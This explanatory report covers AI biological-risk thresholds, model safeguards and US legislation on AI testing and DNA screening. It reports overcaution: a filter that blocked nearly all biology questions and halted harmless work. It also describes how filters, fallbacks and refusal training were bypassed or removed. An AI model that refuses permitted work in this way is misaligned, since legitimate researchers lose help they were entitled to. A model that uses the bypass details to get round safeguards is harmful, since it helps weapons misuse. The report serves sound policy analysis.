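A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic first published its policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two months after Amodei testified. OpenAI and Google have similar policies. Setting the level in advance matters because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that it is safe enough to release.

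Anthropic has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can in effect replace the few experts who could develop new weapons. Amodei's 2023 forecast that many more people might become able to carry out attacks is closer to CB-1.

Anthropic tests its models during training and just before release. It uses automated question sets, uplift trials, red teaming and outside specialists' opinions, according to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, an unofficial summary of the company's documents. Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic therefore assesses its own models, using some evidence from outsiders.

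Anthropic can still release a model that crosses a threshold once it has added safeguards, and it may still conclude that the overall risk is low. *Section 2*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the long reports that companies publish with new models), describes a change of policy in February 2026. Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on general risk assessments, which it publishes regularly. A general assessment can draw on more evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a company has broken its own rule.

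### What "we cannot rule it out" means

Most of the AI companies' decisions about biology in 2025 were precautions, like closing an old bridge to lorries because an engineer cannot confirm that it will hold a 40-tonne one. These decisions show that the companies had doubts about their models' safety, but they do not prove that the models were dangerous.

The doubt comes partly from the tests. Once a model does well on written biology questions, its scores are no longer evidence that it is safe. The company then has to either run a slow, expensive trial with people or treat the model as potentially dangerous.

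Even a good trial may not settle whether AI provides a substantial benefit. The results of the Active Site laboratory trial, for example, were consistent with both no benefit and a substantial one. Given those results, a company that adds safeguards only when it has proof of a benefit could do nothing, while one that adds them unless it can rule out a substantial benefit would have to act.

Acting before the danger is certain makes sense if the burden of safeguards is much smaller than the harm from a disaster. But it makes the announcements easy to misread. People may think that a company that has "activated" its biological safeguards has discovered a dangerous model, or that a "precautionary" step means there was no evidence at all.

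### From doubt to a positive finding

In March 2025, Anthropic still considered its models below the threshold. Its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that the models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps. Expert testers disagreed about how much the latest model had improved. Some saw better knowledge of certain subjects, while others thought its plans still had too many fatal errors. Anthropic said its models were getting closer to the threshold and that it was preparing stronger safeguards.

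When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model, the company could not rule out the relevant uplift in people's ability to make biological weapons. Anthropic explained in September that the decision was precautionary and that it was concerned about people with basic scientific or technical training. At that point, only models in the Opus 4 family had the new filters.

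The warnings grew stronger in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whereas most of the public debate is about beginners.

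In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2. This is a much stronger claim than the one it made about Opus 4. It is still based on tests, and nobody has watched a beginner make a weapon with the model's help.

Anthropic has not been entirely consistent about how sure it is that its models could help malicious actors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, says its assessments "show" that Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos, with stricter safeguards) could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain" and that Anthropic had added safeguards out of caution. That passage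 is mostly about help for sophisticated users, which may explain part of the difference.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is "High". Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help people with a basic relevant background to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. If each company instead compared its new model with whatever was already on the market, every release might look like a small step, and no model would ever cross the threshold.

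OpenAI warned in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use websites and carry out long tasks, and treated it as High in biology. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. In August it took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Both products came out while the Active Site trial was running, so OpenAI could not have known the result. The result probably would not have changed its decision, since the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit.

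Google DeepMind has a threshold for risks from biological and other weapons, and an early-warning level below it. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

| Date | Model | What its developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below the threshold, but getting closer |
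| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that it helps people with basic training |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below the threshold |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1, and below CB-2 on "a much less clear judgment" |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, and below CB-2 with some uncertainty |
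| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Still below CB-2 |

The ratings are hard to compare across companies. Each company uses its own definition, runs its own tests and assigns its own rating, so two ratings may differ more because one company is more cautious than because the models differ.

### Could a model replace an expert?

Anthropic's harder decisions are now about CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, Anthropic had experts work with the model on demanding research problems, including one in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16,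 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

These estimates come from people who had seen or used the model's work, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group who worked without it. The work was also weak on feasibility, and no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10. Anthropic found that the model was very good at searching the literature and at computational analysis, but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. A model like that can save experts a lot of time but can't replace them.

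Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as reaching it. He also doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. His complaint is fair, because if no one knows beforehand what result counts, a company can keep deciding that each small improvement falls just short. The definition has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an "updated threshold" for new biological and chemical weapons among its changes. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but it came only two months after the company had found the previous judgement difficult.

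In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside researchers asked Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1 was released.

Testing a model on its own may also miss part of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an LLM combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. A company can test its model with some of these tools, but other people will keep making new ones after the model is released.

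### How the safeguards work

The oldest safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic was already using it in 2023. It requires few resources and works on every copy of the model, but it is unreliable, so companies now add other systems around the model. An earlier risk report from Anthropic lists real-time filters, later review of conversations, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, investigation of suspicious users, and security for the model's weights.

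The filters are smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on examples it produces from written rules about which topics are allowed. When the filter on Fable 5 detects a restricted request, it passes the request to a less capable model, which answers or declines. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". A user whose innocent question triggers the filter therefore usually gets a weaker answer rather than none.

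A filter can miss a dangerous request or stop a harmless one, and making it stricter usually means it misses fewer dangerous requests but stops more harmless ones. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter stops will be harmless. Suppose ten out of a million biology questions are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest will stop about ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

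Account monitoring can reveal a pattern in requests that look ordinary one at a time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes staff who follow up signals from detection software, partners and public sources, work out what a user was doing, and ban the accounts involved. But this requires the company to keep people's conversations. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable users had to accept 30 days of data retention. A laboratory with confidential results might reasonably object to that.

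Scientists whom Anthropic has vetted can get a less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme, which the company had recently expanded. Vetting lets Anthropic assess the person instead of the request, which may be impossible to assess. It suits well-known institutions better than small laboratories or independent researchers, who may have trouble proving they are legitimate.

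### What the safeguards cost researchers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing the model with the broad block let people who wanted help with software or finance use it straight away.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes people who never mention biology, so the figure at launch must have been far higher for those who ask about little else. Mowshowitz described the range of blocked biological questions as sometimes comically broad. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that harmless requests had set off the filter and that some users' sessions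 had stopped mid-task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. The change mostly helped doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The 85 per cent figure measures only how often the filter triggers. Anthropic checked that the new version would "generally" still catch harmful content, but did not give the share of dangerous requests that get through.

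Tuning the filter better would not fully solve the problem, because the same work can be beneficial or dangerous. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Nobody has estimated how much medical research the restrictions have delayed, so it is hard to judge whether Anthropic has the balance right. The company's argument rests on the size of the possible catastrophe. If even a tiny chance of a pandemic outweighs any ordinary harm, that argument would justify almost any restriction, yet Anthropic relaxed the filter after two months.

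### Whose accounts did Anthropic close?

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts whose work could support the development of biological weapons. It described five cases in a report on misuse of its models. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

News organisations made the cases sound more like weapons plots than Anthropic did. The New York Times ran the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), and CBS News ran *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). CBS was right that the users were scientists. Anthropic calls them "working scientists" but does not assert that they intended any harm. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* included that qualification in its story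 but not in its headline.

Most of the users were doing research that could lead to a treatment or to a weapon. Anthropic became suspicious because of who was behind the work and how they behaved. The users were in countries where the company does not offer its service, and had found ways around the restriction. Some of the research had state support, and the first case involved work planned at a military research institute. One scientist told Claude to keep certain details vague in progress reports. However, someone might also hide their location simply to use a product that is unavailable at home.

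The word "blocked" describes what happened to the accounts more accurately than what happened to the work. In the first case, the filter stopped every exchange connected with a grant application. But the people running the service that the request came through were back within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit some of the research write-ups. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models limited this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

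The filters did not stop the other three projects. In one, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. By August, Fable 5 was passing its blocked questions to Opus 5, so a fallback model can still help a trained scientist a good deal. In the last two cases, Anthropic says the filter let the work through "by design", because it is meant to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons. Anthropic banned those users for breaking its rules on location.

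These cases offer little direct support for a warning about unskilled attackers. All five involve people with scientific training, some with well-equipped laboratories. Anthropic estimated the uplift in only one case, and there it was limited. The cases better support the view that AI companies should also worry about trained people. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they can't show how often beginners try to misuse its models. Anthropic also pointed out that openly malicious requests, which filters are best at stopping, tend to come from less sophisticated people.

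Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company said the findings were evidence of how much such institutions want American AI, but did not show that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot separate good research from bad at this level, and that only users it has checked should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. Andy Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence responsible for biological defence programmes, took a similar view, telling The New York Times that it was imperative to deny access to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. But the government biodefence scientist whom American investigators blamed for the deadly anthrax letters of 2001 would probably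 have passed such vetting.

A user banned by one company can also go to another. Anthropic found that requests its models refused were going to a competitor's more permissive model. It shared its findings with other developers, but that helps only if they want to act on them, and it does nothing about models that people run on their own computers.

### Open-weight models today

Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that still works after a developer publishes a model's weights, but other people can remove it by training the model further. In 2023, Amodei worried less about the open-weight models of the time than about future ones.

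Open-weight models have since stayed close behind the leaders. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate covers general ability, and a model may be strong in mathematics and programming but weaker in biology. Even if the gap in biology were a full year, models comparable to Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic could no longer rule out uplift, would have been free to download by about May 2026.

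There is less public evidence about how much dangerous biological information open-weight models can provide. Amodei said in a February 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out such information. He did not think the model was dangerous yet. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and Anthropic did not publish the full results.

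OpenAI published a more detailed test in August 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how, before the release, the company trained the larger model to be as capable in biology as possible, to imitate a skilled and well-funded attacker. The model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. This was a sensible way to test a model that cannot be recalled once released. The result is only moderately reassuring, though, because o3 had already outscored most virologists on questions in their own fields, and other developers' open models were evidently not far behind gpt-oss.

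Some developers may be closing the gap by copying other companies' models. In its September report, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, whose Qwen family includes many open-weight models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but its safety argument is plausible. Distillation does not pass on a model's safeguards, but Anthropic found that it can pass on dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when the copied answers contain little about biology.

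Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models this material by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

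That is promising for open-weight models, because the protection remains after someone downloads the model. But these were small models, and the researchers found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A much more capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own experiment, also published in August 2025. It reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by about a third, without noticeably harming its other abilities.

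Filtering also has to happen before a training run that can cost many millions of dollars, so it cannot fix models that people have already downloaded. Every developer of a strong open-weight model would have to do it, including those not required to by law or company policy.

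## What has Congress done about it since?

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to test their models for biological dangers or requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check their orders. Members of both parties have proposed laws on each. The existing rules come mainly from the White House, which can change them on its own, and from California and New York.

### The senators' framework and their later bill

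In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for the law they wanted. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from the senator's office, describes its contents. Companies doing high-risk AI development would need a licence. An independent body with expertise in AI would help enforce the law, and companies would be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public. The framework also covered national security and transparency.

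A licensing body could have required the biological tests Amodei wanted and refused a licence to any company that failed them. But the framework was a list of principles, and Blumenthal did not present legislation by the end of 2023, as he had hoped to. The two senators were asking colleagues to accept a new agency, a licensing system and new grounds for lawsuits at once, and too many people probably found something to oppose.

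In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for the most advanced AI systems, and a developer that released one without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department is a sensible choice because its national laboratories already employ weapons scientists. Amodei had asked for both mandatory tests and a standard that systems must meet, but the bill as introduced would require only the tests. It has not become law.

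Congress has had more success with narrower problems. Klobuchar, who asked about faked videos at the 2023 hearing, co-sponsored the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Broader proposals tend to stall. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor.

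### Biden's testing order and what came after it

President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their red teaming. Those results had to cover whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop biological weapons, almost exactly the risk Amodei had described. But companies did not need government approval or a passing result to release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

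Some institutions that came out of the order still exist. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National AI Research Resource, which Amodei had asked Congress to fund, opened as a pilot in January 2024.

More recently, the Trump administration has moved closer to what Amodei asked for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If companies comply, they will have outside auditors sooner than any pending bill could require. But a later president could drop this requirement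 as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

Many campaigners think this is too weak a basis for public safety. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders. They called the leading companies' recent promises of transparency a step forward, but "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for compulsory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

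### Why check orders for DNA?

DNA synthesis screening applies later, once someone has the knowledge and needs the material. A scientist can send a company a sequence of genetic letters and get the matching DNA by post. Some laboratories instead make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser. The trade in synthetic DNA has sped up vaccine development and let small teams do work that once required a major institution.

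A seller that screens orders compares each one with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also verifies that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order something on the list.

Screening's main appeal is that it does not depend on any AI company. A DNA seller can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer got advice from an AI model or learned everything from textbooks. Screening would still be useful if AI removed the knowledge barrier completely. Amodei did not include screening among his three requests in 2023.

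But it covers only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University made this point to *Science* in November 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of the magazine's report. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, similarly treats screening as one part of a plan that also includes detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and responding to them.

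Even some of the strongest supporters of screening are unsure how long it will work. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes it, has found that recent advances in biology and AI require changes to current methods. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, are optimistic about the changes but concede that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they might give it lower priority. This is a reason to keep updating any screening rule, but hardly to go without one in the meantime.

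### The White House's screening rules

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop common safeguards, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 order made screening a condition of federal research money. Under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal funding would have to buy only from companies that screened.

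In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, who had attended the 2023 hearing, wrote to ask what had happened, noting that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). As a result of the delay, federally funded scientists had no settled screening rule for most of 2025 and 2026, the years Amodei had told Congress to prepare for.

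The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a much stricter system. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

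Under the 2024 framework, sellers mostly attested to their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will now set the standards and verify the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NIST will also red-team suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole university, so administrators have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

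The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and biosecurity specialists have found several weaknesses in it. Wang reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but criticised its vague wording and technical gaps. Gronvall was concerned about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace.

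A larger gap is that the policy does not cover anyone who works without federal money. A private company or an individual can still buy from a seller that doesn't screen. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned about this before the policy appeared, and argued that only clearer authority from Congress could close the gap. The White House wants suppliers to screen all their orders but cannot make them do so. Sellers with some federally funded customers may well screen everyone for convenience. Those with none have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do.

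(The White House issued a separate policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that it bans federal funding for some of that research and sets up a group to monitor where AI and biology meet, but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.)

### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

In January 2026, Klobuchar and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the main Senate bill on screening, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would apply to everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to everyone who sells them the machines that make it, including resellers. The bill would apply whether or not the customer had federal funding.

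The Secretary of Commerce would have one year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Sellers would check orders against an official list of dangerous sequences and verify their customers. They would also share information about suspicious orders, while protecting customers' privacy, to make patterns across companies easier to notice. NIST would develop the technical standards, and auditors would test sellers at random intervals.

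The Attorney General could take a seller that broke the rules to court, where a judge could order it to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. Those sums are small for a large business. Losing approved status could cost a seller more, because anyone who receives federal funds would then have to buy elsewhere. That would not affect a seller with only private customers, so a court order is probably the most important sanction for such companies.

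To limit the burden on science, the bill would allow faster reviews for universities and other institutions with a good record, and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. It would also give the White House 90 days to assess how well the government oversees biological risks in general. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome this assessment in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* because they think the country still lacks clear and accountable oversight.

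The bill has support from companies it would regulate. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Cotton's office, lists endorsements from Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, among others. Firms that already screen would gain from a rule that imposes the same costs on competitors that don't. This makes their support less surprising, but it doesn't make the rule bad. A more serious concern is that the industry might gain too much influence over how officials write and enforce the rules. Hopkins (2026) identifies this risk, along with gridlock in Congress, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

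Another objection is that American law has limited reach. A seller abroad could ignore it, or serve customers in other countries without screening them. Hopkins argues that foreign companies may screen anyway for access to the American market. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for a small company that sells only at home. The bill as introduced covers only sales to people in the United States, and NTI wants any final law to cover American sellers' foreign customers too.

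Some members of Congress prefer voluntary standards. In July 2026, the House passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which directs NIST to develop screening standards with industry. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* presents the absence of "new federal mandates" as one of the bill's merits. Better standards would help careful sellers screen more effectively, but no seller would have to follow them.

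The Cotton–Klobuchar bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026 and had not become law by early December. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

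### The executives' letter of June 2026

The most prominent appeal for such a law came on 4 June 2026, in an open letter signed by Amodei, Altman, Suleyman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and dozens of scientists and former officials. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to make screening compulsory for sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it, and to require those sellers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that had got past screening.

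That last request goes beyond the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, which, as introduced, has no explicit rule on how long sellers must keep their records. The White House policy has one, but only for suppliers to federally funded researchers.

The letter is more cautious about AI than Amodei was in 2023. It describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and refers to "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers will erode. The signatories had to agree on one text, so Amodei himself might have put it differently. One of them was Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. He could sign because the letter states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

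The executives had little to lose because they were asking for rules on another industry. But leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, also signed. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Fortune that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). The signatories wanted Congress to act that session, but six months later it had not.

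### Would the new AI bills require testing before release?

Screening addresses the materials, but Amodei's central request in 2023 was for a law requiring new AI models to pass safety tests before release. Three frontier AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ over what a company must do first.

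Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Amodei's request because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. In July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described a version that included independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision adds no binding safety standards, so models would not have to pass a fixed test.

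The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. On-site evaluators could notice a dangerous ability during training rather than only at the end. Amodei also wanted developers to test during training. The draft would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

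Whether a company needs approval or only faces a possible ban matters most when tests can neither prove a danger nor rule it out, as happened with several Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2025. A company that needs approval has to wait until the regulator is satisfied, but if the regulator can only block, the company can presumably go ahead unless officials act in time.

A law would also have to settle who does the testing. At a Senate hearing in the summer of 2026, a witness, Ramzanali, told Senator Maria Cantwell that the government should do it, which already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. In the exchange, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), he compared letting companies certify themselves to answering a national security threat with paperwork. He also said officials should look at access to biological materials and automated laboratories,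 because a model is only one part of the danger.

None of the three proposals is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January. They do not include Klobuchar's AI safety bill with two Republicans, which Gold had expected as early as mid-September. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If he is right, Anthropic was asking for less in 2026 than Amodei had asked for in 2023.

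### What states already require

California has gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Those risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

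Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, and it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

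These state laws give legal force to policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which were previously voluntary. But they require openness about testing more than they require safety, because each company still chooses its own capability thresholds and tests. A developer could comply by publishing a lax threshold and following it.

Congress could still override state AI laws. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have suspended them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies dislike following different rules in different states, and one good national law would be simpler. But replacing state laws with a weaker national one would reduce protection, so ARI and its allies asked senators to set a minimum that states could exceed. By December, none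 of the three main federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues found remarkable.

The table compares Amodei's three requests with the rules in place in early December 2026.

| What Amodei asked for in 2023 | What the rules were in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A secure AI supply chain, with strict cybersecurity standards for frontier developers | No general federal standard for developers. California makes large ones publish and follow their own plans for protecting unreleased models |
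| Compulsory safety tests that a model must pass before release | No federal law. The White House is pressing for outside audits, and California requires published risk assessments but no passing result |
| Public money for the science of measuring AI systems | No major new programme in law. NIST has a testing centre and the research resource has a pilot, both of which began through executive action |

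## Does Amodei's position as a seller of AI weaken the warning?

Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, but it doesn't make his warning false. Some critics say he exaggerates the danger to sell AI or hold back competitors. Others say he is building the technology he warns about. Outside researchers can check many of his claims about AI and biology, although much of the evidence about Anthropic's newest models comes from Anthropic.

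### Does alarm help Anthropic?

A company that warns its product might help someone make a biological weapon is also telling customers and investors that the product is very good at biology. Quartz made a related point when it said Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers also read as a "positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha describes a "familiar critique" that Amodei stokes public fear to protect his market position or slow down competitors. Ojha rejects this critique and sees Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

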